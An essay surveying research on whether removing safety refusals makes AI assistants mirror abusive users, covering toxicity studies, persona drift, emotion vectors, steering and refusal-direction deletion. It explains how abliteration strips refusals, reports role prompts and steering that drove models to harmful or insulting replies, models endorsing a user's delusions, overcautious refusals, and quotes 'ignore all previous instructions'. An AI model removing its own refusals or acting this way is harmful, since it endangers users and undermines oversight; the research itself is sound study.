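The classifier flagged 68 replies in 31 conversations, and most of them repeated the attacker's language. In 30 of those conversations, the assistant reused pairs of consecutive words from the attacker. One assistant listed the insults it had received, starting with "Ugh, your opinion is worthless", and answered each calmly. Another suggested saying that you feel unheard instead of calling someone "a pathetic excuse for a human being". Both replies contain an insult, so a high score is understandable, but neither attacks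 the user.

Takács treats these echoes as a safety failure and worries that rereading the insults could harm people's health. The echoes may well be unpleasant to read, but they are evidence against mirroring because the assistants repeated hostile words without directing them at anyone.

Word overlap can't show that every flagged reply was harmless, because people also reuse each other's words to retaliate. A real counter-insult seems most likely in the two conversations where more than half of the assistant's replies scored as toxic. A person could settle this by reading all 68 replies in an afternoon.

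The same error could distort a test of refusal removal. Suppose a safety-tuned model responds to a string of slurs without repeating them, while its uncensored version quotes them to suggest politer wording. The uncensored version would get the higher toxicity score, even though neither attacked the user. Labelers therefore need to check whom each reply attacks.

The numbers in Takács's report are also inconsistent. It gives a total of 400 hostile conversations, but its percentages for individual models imply 50 per model, or 300 in total. At the stated twelve rounds each, 300 conversations would contain 3,600 replies and 400 would contain 4,800, yet the report gives 4,050. The toxic replies for each model do add up to the reported 68, and the rate is between 1.4 and 1.9 percent with any of these totals, so the contrast with the attacker still holds.

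The more specific claims are weaker. The finding that Qwen2.5 was especially severe once it failed rests on one conversation. The evidence also doesn't support Takács's suggestion that long exposure gradually weakens safety. The first toxic reply came between rounds 3 and 6 on average, but a single toxic reply placed at random among twelve rounds would come at round 6.5 on average.

### Hostile users outside the laboratory

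Real angry users are less predictable than scripted abuse. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot after moderators had removed one of their comments and a classifier had scored it as toxic. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and the 553 conversations took place in 2023 and 2024. Around a fifth included trolling or hostility, such as swearing at the bot or trying to manipulate it into misbehaving.

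The researchers read 150 of the conversations closely and concluded that the chatbots "never responded in anger or frustration". This is better evidence against mirroring than a low toxicity score, since people read the replies in context. But the chatbots were instructed to help users reflect on their behaviour, a role that calls for patient replies. The conversations were also short, with a median of three messages from each side. If the share of hostile conversations was the same among the 150 as in the full set, only about thirty of them were hostile.

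Calm replies did not always calm users, and an assistant that never insults anyone can apparently make a user angrier by sounding superior. Many users found the bots condescending, and one asked whether the bot's purpose was "to piss me off". For a second group, the researchers made the bots more casual and had them open with a general question instead of asking about the removed comment. Hostility appeared in 11 percent of those conversations, down from 29 percent in the first group. Some of that drop may reflect who took part, because the researchers also changed the invitation and a smaller share of people accepted it.

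Hostility towards assistants is much rarer among ordinary users. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, recorded in 2023 on sites where people try out and compare chatbots. After correcting for false alarms, they estimate that 0.9 percent of user messages mistreated the assistant. Mistreatment included insults, threats, attempts to override the assistant's rules and attempts to coerce it into sexual content.

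These forms of mistreatment come at different points in a conversation. Coercive messages, such as "ignore all previous instructions", are most common at the start. The researchers' word list flagged them in 1.14 percent of first messages, 0.53 percent of second messages and 0.74 percent of twelfth messages. Insults, threats and swearing rose from 0.84 percent of first messages to 1.25 percent of twelfth messages. Among conversations with at least twelve user messages, the rate more than doubled between the second message and the twelfth, so patient users dropping out early can't explain the rise.

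The rise in insults is less certain than the early peak in coercion, because the word list was much worse at finding insults. In a check of flagged messages, 82 percent of those flagged as attempts to override the rules were genuine, compared with 30 percent of those flagged as insults and under 12 percent of those flagged as profanity. The rise might only reflect people swearing more about other things as a chat goes on. If the pattern is real, a realistic test would start with an ordinary request and let abuse build after several failures. Guey and colleagues' scripts follow that order, but they always reach sustained abuse within five messages, which few real users do.

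Zeng and colleagues' word list flagged hostility in 3.16 percent of user messages that followed an apology from the assistant and 1.66 percent of those that followed any other reply. The researchers suggest that assistants sometimes apologize to appease users instead of fixing the problem. That would annoy most people, but assistants also apologize because they have made a mistake, and the mistake alone could provoke the next insult. Some users were also angry already. With other features of the conversation held equal, the odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology as after other replies, but only 1.25 times as high when the researchers also accounted for whether the user's previous message had been hostile.

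Refusals predicted user hostility at least as strongly as apologies did. A model that rarely refuses might therefore provoke less hostility, at least from users who want something the original model would decline.

Uncensored models may nevertheless attract more hostile users. Harassment in users' first messages varied more than fifteenfold between models, even after the researchers removed duplicated prompts, while harassment after a reply varied less than sevenfold. Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the difference comes from which users a model attracts, and that base and "uncensored" models attract adversarial ones. Logs from an uncensored model could therefore contain more quarrels than logs from the original model, even if both models answered the same insult in the same way.

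### Letting the assistant end the conversation

Some developers let their models leave a conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end rare, extreme conversations after attempts to redirect the user had failed. According to *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025), Claude should do this only as a last resort, must warn the user first, and must never do it when someone may be at risk of suicide or violence. The user can start a new chat afterwards.

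Anthropic introduced the feature out of concern for the model's welfare and has since added a rule for users. Shanklin's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) reported the announcement on 8 October 2026, and the rule took effect on 12 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the rule covers extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, but not ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. A user who calls an assistant a worthless idiot over a crashing program would probably not break it. Ending the conversation remains Anthropic's main response to abuse on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, its programming tool.

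Microsoft took an earlier, blunter approach with its Bing chatbot, instructing it to stop responding and end the conversation whenever it was in a confrontation with the user. An automatic filter could also end conversations. Users complained that conversations ended in these ways too often. Ensign and colleagues think Microsoft mainly wanted to avoid controversial output.

The ability to end a conversation works differently from a default of courtesy like OpenAI's, because a quarrel can't escalate after one side has left, however strongly each side reacted to the other's hostility. This ability depends on the software around the model, so someone who runs an uncensored model at home decides whether to provide it. A fair comparison with the original model has to give it to both versions or neither.

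To test whether models would leave conversations, Ensign and colleagues gave them real chat transcripts and several ways to exit. After correcting for errors, they estimate that models would leave between 0.06 and 7 percent of real conversations, depending on the model and the type of exit. The reasons for leaving included abusive users, harmful requests and, more surprisingly, users correcting the model's mistakes. The benchmark that the researchers built from these cases consists of single messages, so it includes no abusive users and can't measure how often abuse makes a model leave.

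The study casts doubt on the idea that a model that seldom refuses will also seldom leave. Prompts designed to bypass refusals made models refuse less but tended to make them leave more. After Qwen3-8B was abliterated, its estimated rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3 percent to as much as 31 percent with some types of exit. Part of this increase comes from the estimation method, which for those exits multiplied the chance of leaving by the chance of not refusing. The estimate therefore rises when refusals disappear, even if the model leaves no more often. With another type of exit, two of the three abliterated versions left less often than the original.

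### Whether tuning keeps assistants calm

Testing the third premise, that safety tuning holds hostility back, requires a comparison with models that lack the tuning. Older chatbots allow a rough comparison. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) found that the public chatbots of its time were prone to giving toxic replies to toxic messages. Safety tuning has become routine since then, but models have also become much larger and learnt from different text, so the improvement in newer models could have several causes.

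Assistants may stay calm partly because their task is to reply. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) tested four tuned models on continuing emotional social-media posts and on responding to them. The models generally made the emotion more neutral, especially when responding, even though their weights were the same in both tasks. The posts did not attack the models, so insults might have a different effect.

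The closest thing to a controlled comparison measures distress instead of hostility. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles, repeatedly rejected their answers, and scored the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. The average score for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns, and more than 70 percent of its conversations reached a high level of distress. The figure was under 1 percent for every model tested outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

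The user's messages in that test were all mild, along the lines of "No, that's not right. Try again," so a harsher script can't explain the rise, though it could explain the late departures that Guey and colleagues recorded. Something was accumulating, perhaps the repeated failures or the model's own distressed replies in the context window. But Gemma mostly agreed with the user's criticism and attacked only itself, apologizing for its "absolutely abysmal performance".

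Soligo and colleagues then compared base models with their tuned versions. They gave each model the beginning of a reply and scored how it continued. The base versions of Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute's OLMo showed broadly similar levels of distress. Tuning reduced it in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. When the beginning was neutral, 6 percent of tuned Gemma's continuations showed high distress, compared with 2 percent for base Gemma and none for tuned Qwen or OLMo.

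Tuning therefore affects how a model behaves under pressure, but not always for the better. If tuning affects hostility in the same way, some original models may be ruder than their base models, and the third premise would be false for them.

The researchers also trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, one calm and one distressed, so that it would prefer the calm one. High-distress replies fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent across all the tests, including those with aggressive or sarcastic users. Because the model was otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that tuning can cause composure. The training targeted frustration over puzzles, not harmful requests, which suggests that developers can teach composure separately from refusal. Removing refusals might then leave composure intact.

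The experiment also bears on whether tuning suppresses an unwanted reply or replaces it. A model processes text through a series of layers, the last of which are closest to the choice of words. Training only the layers from the 40th onwards did little, while training layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them. Signs of negative emotion inside the model also decreased. The training therefore seems to have changed more than the final wording, so there may be no suppressed distressed reply for someone to bring back. However, when the researchers had the retrained Gemma continue from near the end of an existing breakdown, 38 percent of its continuations were still highly distressed.

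Further training can accidentally make a model less composed. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) produced 1,279 small datasets that made a small model act distressed more often, and many of these datasets looked ordinary. Retraining a model to comply with every request could have the same effect.

The third premise is only half supported for hostility itself. Tuned assistants rarely seem to insult users who abuse them, although the best evidence comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small open-weight models. None of these studies shows that the same models would have insulted those users without safety tuning. The method of Soligo and colleagues could test that directly. Researchers would give a base model and its tuned version the same abusive conversation and the same neutral first words of a reply, then count how often each goes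 on to attack the user.

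## Drift away from the assistant character in long conversations

If an even temper belongs to the character a model plays, a conversation might make the model hostile by moving it out of that character, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this movement persona drift. Unlike a model that mirrors the user's hostility, a drifted model may be playing someone who would be rude to anybody. In the equation $r = c + d \cdot u$, drift could therefore raise $c$ during a conversation while the gain $d$ stayed the same.

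### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about its search chatbot's first week, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies outside its "designed tone". GeekWire reported that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had found one conversation with Bing so unsettling that he could not sleep afterwards.

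Microsoft suggested two causes for Bing Chat's strange behavior. Very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tried at times to "respond or reflect in the tone" of the questions, according to the passage quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. This second cause is convergence and, with an angry user, possibly mirroring. Microsoft soon limited conversations to six turns, which would help with confusion in long chats, but a model can reflect a user's tone in its first reply. Microsoft said only that it believed these were the causes, and a user's account of a strange conversation cannot show which one was responsible.

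### Locating the assistant character inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured drift inside three tuned open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the researchers wanted to know where that point lies when a model plays the assistant and when it plays someone else.

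The researchers started with 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which made 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character and an acerbic one should answer differently. The researchers used another language model to identify replies that were out of character, and discarded them. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens in each role's remaining replies to get a vector for that role. For comparison, they collected replies from the model with a neutral prompt or none.

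The role vectors differed from one another mainly along one line, which was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, with bards and ghosts towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the tip of the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

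Here $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average of the vectors for roles that it fully played. Each turn's position on the axis is a single number, the projection onto $v$ of the average activation over the tokens of the model's reply. The projection measures how far that average extends in the direction of $v$. If it falls over the conversation, the model is moving away from the assistant.

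When the researchers shifted the models' activations along the axis, away from the assistant, the models more readily took on other identities. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real one. With its activations shifted, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

The axis measures civility only loosely. A low projection shows that a model has left its usual character, but the new character isn't necessarily rude. Among the traits most similar to Llama's default assistant were "patient" and "diplomatic", and among the least similar were "petty" and "sarcastic". But the far end also includes hermits and poets, and an angel lies about as far from the assistant as a demon does.

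Part of the assistant's good nature seems to predate its training as an assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axis from tuned models and used it to steer two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the base models more often described helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants, or called themselves friendly or kind. This supports the doubt about the third premise, since a model might stay calm even without safety tuning.

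### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues studied when models leave the assistant character by having other language models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks about emotional problems, and philosophical discussions about AI. Three models played the user, in case one of them behaved unusually. Each tested model received no system prompt and had 100 conversations of each kind with each simulated user, lasting up to 15 turns.

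During coding and writing, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. In an analysis of individual messages, practical questions and requests for a specific piece of work kept the models in character. The models drifted away from the assistant character when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked them to write in a particular voice, or pressed them to reflect on their own nature.

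None of the four kinds of conversation included a user who was hostile throughout, so the study does not show whether hostility causes drift. The closest example is a user who complains, "You're still hedging", and accuses the model of performing a routine. That message is impatient, but it also demands that the model talk about its inner workings. Other messages with that demand caused drift too, so the impatience may have had no additional effect.

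The user whose program keeps crashing sends messages that combine an attack with a technical request. On this evidence, the request should help keep the model in character, whatever effect the insult has. A user who sends only abuse would not provide that help. Researchers could test this by sending the same insults with and without a programming question and comparing the projections turn by turn. The tests in which assistants faced five increasingly abusive messages always included a task, so they may have made the assistants look steadier than they would be with a user who only wanted to quarrel.

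Lu and colleagues also asked whether drift builds on itself. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If hostility worked the same way, a user who calmed down would soon get calm replies.

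However, a message also indicates what kind of conversation it comes from. One about hands shaking at a pottery class probably comes from a therapy-like conversation, where projections were low anyway. Pooling the four kinds of conversation could therefore overstate the effect of the latest message. Soligo and colleagues also measured rising distress in Gemma 3 over eight turns although the user's messages stayed mild, so some reactions do accumulate. Length can also matter because models give the system prompt less weight as a conversation continues. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work by Li and colleagues in which this led models to lose a character set by the system prompt within a few turns.

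Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice while its position was far from the assistant's. The user then asked ordinary questions about researching investments, and the model returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

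### What drifting models did

In the study's most alarming conversations, the models were too warm. When a user who believed they were awakening an AI mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another chat, Qwen promised to be an isolated user's companion forever. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. These replies could do far more harm than an insult, but they agreed with the user. Drift in these cases made the models more accommodating, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about hostility.

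A larger test linked drift to harmful replies in general. The researchers gave each model an opening turn in one of the 275 roles, measured its position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question, such as one about carrying out a ransomware attack. Models that had moved further from the assistant gave harmful answers more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the assistant end of the axis were very rarely harmful.

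"Harmful" in that test mainly meant helping with something dangerous, which refusals are supposed to prevent. The result therefore links refusal to the assistant character. It would support the fourth premise if civility depended on the same character and removing refusals disturbed that character, but the study did not count insults or remove refusals.

### Holding a model in character

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift with activation capping. While the model runs, software checks how far its activations extend towards the assistant and corrects them if they fall below a threshold $\tau$:

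$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer and $\langle h, v \rangle$ is its projection onto the axis, with $v$ scaled to length 1, as Lambert specifies. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for this projection. Suppose the threshold is 5. An activation with a projection of 7 doesn't change, because 7 − 5 is 2, and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. If the projection is 2, then 2 − 5 is −3, and the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 5. The formula changes only the activation's component along the axis.

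The threshold that worked best was the 25th percentile of the projections in the researchers' role-playing data. They had to correct several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle or later part of the model.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt telling the model to play a character likely to answer it. Without capping, the three models gave harmful replies to between 65 and 89 percent of these combinations, compared with under 5 percent of the questions alone. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose this setting after trying many on these same tests, so the effect might be slightly weaker on new prompts.

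The researchers also replayed the troubling conversations with capping, using the same user messages. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognized signs of serious distress.

The same method could show whether drift contributes to hostile replies. If a model insults an abusive user without capping but stays civil when capping holds its projection in the normal range, leaving the assistant character probably contributed to the insult. If it insults the user just as often with capping, the model can evidently be hostile without leaving the assistant character.

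### Whose anger the model represents

Even a model that stays in character has to recognize a user's anger to respond sensibly. If it represented anger the same way regardless of who was angry, reading an insult might make it more likely to write one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

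Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all of them to get a vector for each one, such as "angry" or "calm". Their method resembles the one for roles and has a precursor in persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to monitor and adjust traits such as the tendency to flatter users.

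To separate the speakers, the researchers then generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant with randomly assigned emotions, such as an excited person and a melancholy assistant. This let them compare four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of who felt it and who was talking.

The vector for the current speaker's emotion was much the same whether the person or the assistant was talking. The vector for the other speaker's emotion pointed in an almost unrelated direction. So while Claude writes a reply, it represents the user's anger separately from the assistant's own, and one can be strong while the other is weak. This makes it less likely that mirroring happens in the simplest way, with the user's anger directly becoming the model's.

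Mirroring could still happen indirectly. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion seemed to include some information about how the current speaker might react, and a reaction to anger can be soothing or vengeful. The researchers also found no representation of anger specific to users. They got similar vectors when they replaced the human and assistant labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model appears to use the same representations for a furious customer and a furious assistant, and which of the two they apply to depends on whose turn it is.

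A small experiment shows that Claude's representation of emotion before a reply can differ from its representation at the end of the user's message. The researchers gave Claude eight messages whose emotional tone should differ from that of a good reply. In one, the user complained that the last response was "completely unhelpful" and had wasted their time. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the end of each message and again at the marker just before Claude's reply, and found the two sets of measurements only weakly correlated (0.11). The "loving" vector became more active before the reply in every case. When the user criticized Claude, its representation was calm, and it replied, "I appreciate you being direct with me."

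Activity just before a reply predicted the emotion in the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. A correlation of 0.59 is still considerable, and is hard to reconcile with the 0.11 unless the researchers calculated the two figures on different selections of data. In any case, the complaint was mild and contained no insults, and there was no second message.

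Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting mood, an emotion that stays active while a character talks about something else. Their best candidate for one worked on their own test dialogues, but in ordinary text it responded to little that was recognizably emotional. The emotion vectors they trust reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words. If Claude became angrier over a long quarrel, it might be repeatedly drawing on the earlier insults in its context window, without staying angry in between. The researchers do not rule out that their methods missed a lasting mood.

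### What makes Claude hostile, and what training changed

Claude can attack a user in its own voice if someone alters its activations. The researchers asked it to describe what it is like to explain science in simple terms, and strengthened the "hostile" vector. At a moderate setting, Claude's reply began, "You want me to 'dumb it down'? Fine." At a stronger setting, it called the user "a pathetic little worm". The request was polite, so the hostility was unprovoked rather than mirrored. Even after extensive post-training, the model could still insult a user without playing a motorist or a villain.

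In a test with users who held implausible beliefs, weakening "calm", "happy" or "loving" made Claude harsher, and strengthening them made it more inclined to agree with the user. For example, a user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters. With "calm" strongly suppressed, Claude swore, told the user they were having a breakdown, and ordered them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. A model may therefore become abusive because something has made it less calm, even if nothing has made it angrier.

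The researchers also compared Claude with its base model by measuring the same emotion vectors in both just before a reply. Post-training made "spiteful" and "obstinate" less active, along with cheerful emotions such as "playful" and "exuberant", and made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active. The researchers suggest that training moved the model away from both fawning enthusiasm and defensive hostility. This is some of the most direct support for the third premise so far, but the study measured activations rather than insults in the model's replies, and it tested the effect of all post-training rather than safety tuning alone.

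The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally difficult questions (correlation 0.90), though somewhat larger for the difficult ones. If the same is true of hostile replies, post-training mostly lowered the constant $c$, making the model less spiteful towards everyone, and had a smaller effect on the gain $d$. Removing that training would then increase the model's general rudeness more than its mirroring.

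The "angry" vector was active when Claude considered and refused harmful requests, such as one for features designed to addict children. So refusing and staying calm are not simply two effects of the same internal state, and a model that refuses less might even have fewer occasions for anger. The researchers also found a representation of "deflected" emotion, which is active when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. Measuring it while Claude responds politely to abuse could help show whether Claude still represents anger internally.

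### Steering a contemptuous model back to civility

Researchers may also be able to make a hostile model civil again. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried this with models that had been civil until a system prompt ordered "open contempt, insults, and personal attacks".

The researchers collected replies to 51 provocative requests under both civil and abusive system prompts, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from the model's activations. This gave them a direction from abusive to civil and a boundary between the two. They then compared three ways of using the direction and boundary on 42 new requests. One added the same push to every token. The other two resembled capping and corrected only tokens on the abusive side of the boundary. One of these moved the tokens to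 a target value, and the other reflected them across the boundary.

The table gives the average civility of the replies, which another language model scored from 0 to 100. The last three columns all use the abusive system prompt.

| Model | Civil prompt | Abusive prompt, no steering | Same push for all tokens | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.2 | 19.6 | 85.0 | 83.1 | 79.0 |
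| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.6 | 20.8 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 93.3 |

All three methods restored most of the lost civility, but the uniform push made Llama's answers to ordinary instructions much worse. At the strength used in the table, a judge preferred them to the unsteered model's answers only 6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss. With the selective methods, the figure stayed between 44 and 53 percent. Herbster and colleagues measured usefulness at a slightly different layer from civility, so the two results are not for exactly the same intervention.

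The hostility in this experiment came from an instruction, and each request got only one reply. Steering might work less well against a user who keeps provoking the model. The researchers describe the abusive prompt as aimed at the people a user mentions, so some of the insults may have targeted a colleague or relative instead of the user. In a separate test of ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, the methods kept models compassionate even when a prompt told them to be dismissive, but coldness towards someone in distress is a different problem from trading insults.

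The researchers steered the model both while it read the prompt and while it replied. Steering only the reply worked less well in their experiments on compassion and honesty. They think steering during reading weakens the hostile instruction before the answer begins. With an abusive user, it might also change how the model processes the insults, which would make it hard to tell whether steering had restored the model's restraint or made the insults less provoking.

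Herbster and colleagues also retrained Llama on risky financial advice, which made it less honest on unrelated questions. An honesty direction taken from the model before retraining still worked afterwards, raising the retrained model's honesty score from 46 to 79 percent, above the original model's 56 percent. They did not try this with civility. If a civility direction also survived changes to the weights, researchers could take one from an original model and use it to check how much of the assistant's civility remains in an uncensored version.

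## What removing refusals changes in a model and what it leaves

The fourth premise holds only if removing refusals also weakens civility. Abliteration can make a model ruder only if the model's civility depends on the direction that abliteration deletes. Retraining can also make a model ruder through the tone of the new examples.

### The refusal direction

Researchers find the refusal direction much as they find the Assistant Axis, by subtracting one average activation from another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a chat model's activations on harmful requests with its activations on harmless ones:

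$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Deleting the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Deleting the direction means subtracting, from every activation $x$, the part that lies along it. If $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, then $\hat{r} \cdot x$ is how far the activation extends along it, and the new activation is

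$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Two coordinates are enough to show the effect, though real activations have thousands. Suppose activations average (5, 4) on harmful requests and (2, 0) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). An activation at (6, 3) has a component of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6 along $\hat{r}$. Subtracting 6 times $\hat{r}$ leaves (2.4, −1.8), which has a component of 0 along $\hat{r}$.

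Now suppose that the model's civility is how far its activation extends along some other direction $c$. If $c$ is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to refusal, civility measures 3 both before and after the deletion. If $c$ is (1, 0), which partly overlaps with refusal, civility falls from 6 to 2.4. In general, the deletion reduces it by

$$(c \cdot \hat{r}) \times (\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

The first factor is the overlap between civility and refusal, and the second is how strongly the current text activates refusal. If either is zero, civility doesn't change. This is a simplification, because later layers process the altered activations, but it turns the fourth premise into something researchers could measure.

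The example also shows why abliteration can affect conversations in which the original model would not have refused. The average activation for a harmless request, at (2, 0), extends 1.2 units along the refusal direction. Deletion also removes those 1.2 units, which moves the activation to (1.28, −0.96). The edited model's internal state therefore differs from the original model's when both read the same harmless request.

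### What survives the deletion

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) deleted the refusal direction from three chat models and tested what else changed. In one test, each model judged right from wrong in 48 short scenarios.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | After | Correct moral judgements, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
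| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

The deletion removed refusal completely from OLMo and Qwen but only halved it in Llama, so a model labeled "abliterated" can still refuse nearly half of harmful requests. All three models still represented moral categories after the deletion, and a simple classifier could identify these categories from the activations with perfect accuracy.

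Refusal and moral understanding seem to develop at different times. Reblitz-Richardson tracked both across OLMo's published training checkpoints. The representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and post-training shifted it once without rebuilding it. The refusal direction was mostly new in post-training, with a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model, where 1 would mean the same direction. Civility might survive deleting the refusal direction if it also depends partly on pretraining, as the experiments with steered base models suggested.

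Llama is the exception that gives the fourth premise some support. Deleting the refusal direction made it get seven more of the 48 scenarios wrong, while deleting random directions of the same size left its score at about 75 percent. Even at half strength, the deletion lowered its moral judgement score by 8 points, although Llama still refused 90 percent of harmful requests. Llama's refusal direction therefore encoded more than refusal. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that OLMo's refusals depend mostly on a narrow signal that a request is harmful, whereas Llama's draw on a wide range of moral content.

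Moral judgement doesn't guarantee civility, because a model can identify an insult as wrong and still write it, as ChatGPT did for the motorists. A more relevant test deleted from OLMo a direction that separates text in the assistant's voice from neutral writing. This changed OLMo's decision on only one of 100 harmful requests, so refusal in OLMo hardly depends on the assistant's voice. But the fourth premise requires the voice to depend on refusal, and this test cannot show whether it does.

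In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pushing a model along its refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of whether the request was harmful. A different direction controlled that judgement. A model edited to remove refusals may therefore still represent an insult as hurtful to the person who would read it.

Some models have no single refusal direction to delete. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, deleting the best candidate direction reversed only 4 percent of refusals. Deleting another seemed to remove 88 percent, but only because the model stopped writing coherent text. An uncensored version of such a model was probably made with a different kind of edit, which may have quite different side effects.

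### Different refusals, different wording

Declining to continue with an abusive user is also a refusal, but it has little to do with dangerous requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests for hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. Two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

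Deleting the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests. The models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the requests they had previously declined for reasons unrelated to safety. None of the eleven kinds of refusal covered an assistant that stops because the user is abusive, so it is unclear whether abliteration would remove that response. If it belongs with the refusals unrelated to safety, many uncensored models would still set boundaries and leave abusive conversations. That would be consistent with the abliterated Qwen model that, by some estimates, left conversations more often than the original model.

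The directions also influence how a model refuses. When Joad and colleagues added any of them strongly enough, the model refused nearly everything, but its refusals ranged from citing a policy to asking for missing information.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found two directions in Google's Gemma 2 9B, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The two were about 75 degrees apart. Both overlapped with the usual refusal direction, but the harmful-request direction overlapped much more.

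They then asked the model ten questions about itself that it already declined to answer, and added the usual refusal direction while it responded. The model still refused most of them, but in different words. Words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 uses per 100 tokens. When they added a random direction of the same size instead, the rate was at most 2.16. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the unaltered model introduced itself as Gemma, while the altered one said that it would not "assist in any illegal or harmful activities".

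So the refusal direction does carry some tone, and deleting it could change how a model sounds. But the tone is that of a stern warning, and Khindkar and Povarova did not count insults or courtesies. A user who asks for help with a crashing program and gets a lecture about illegal activities would probably be annoyed. Removing that tone might make the user less hostile, whether or not it changed the assistant's own hostility.

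### Side effects where there was nothing to refuse

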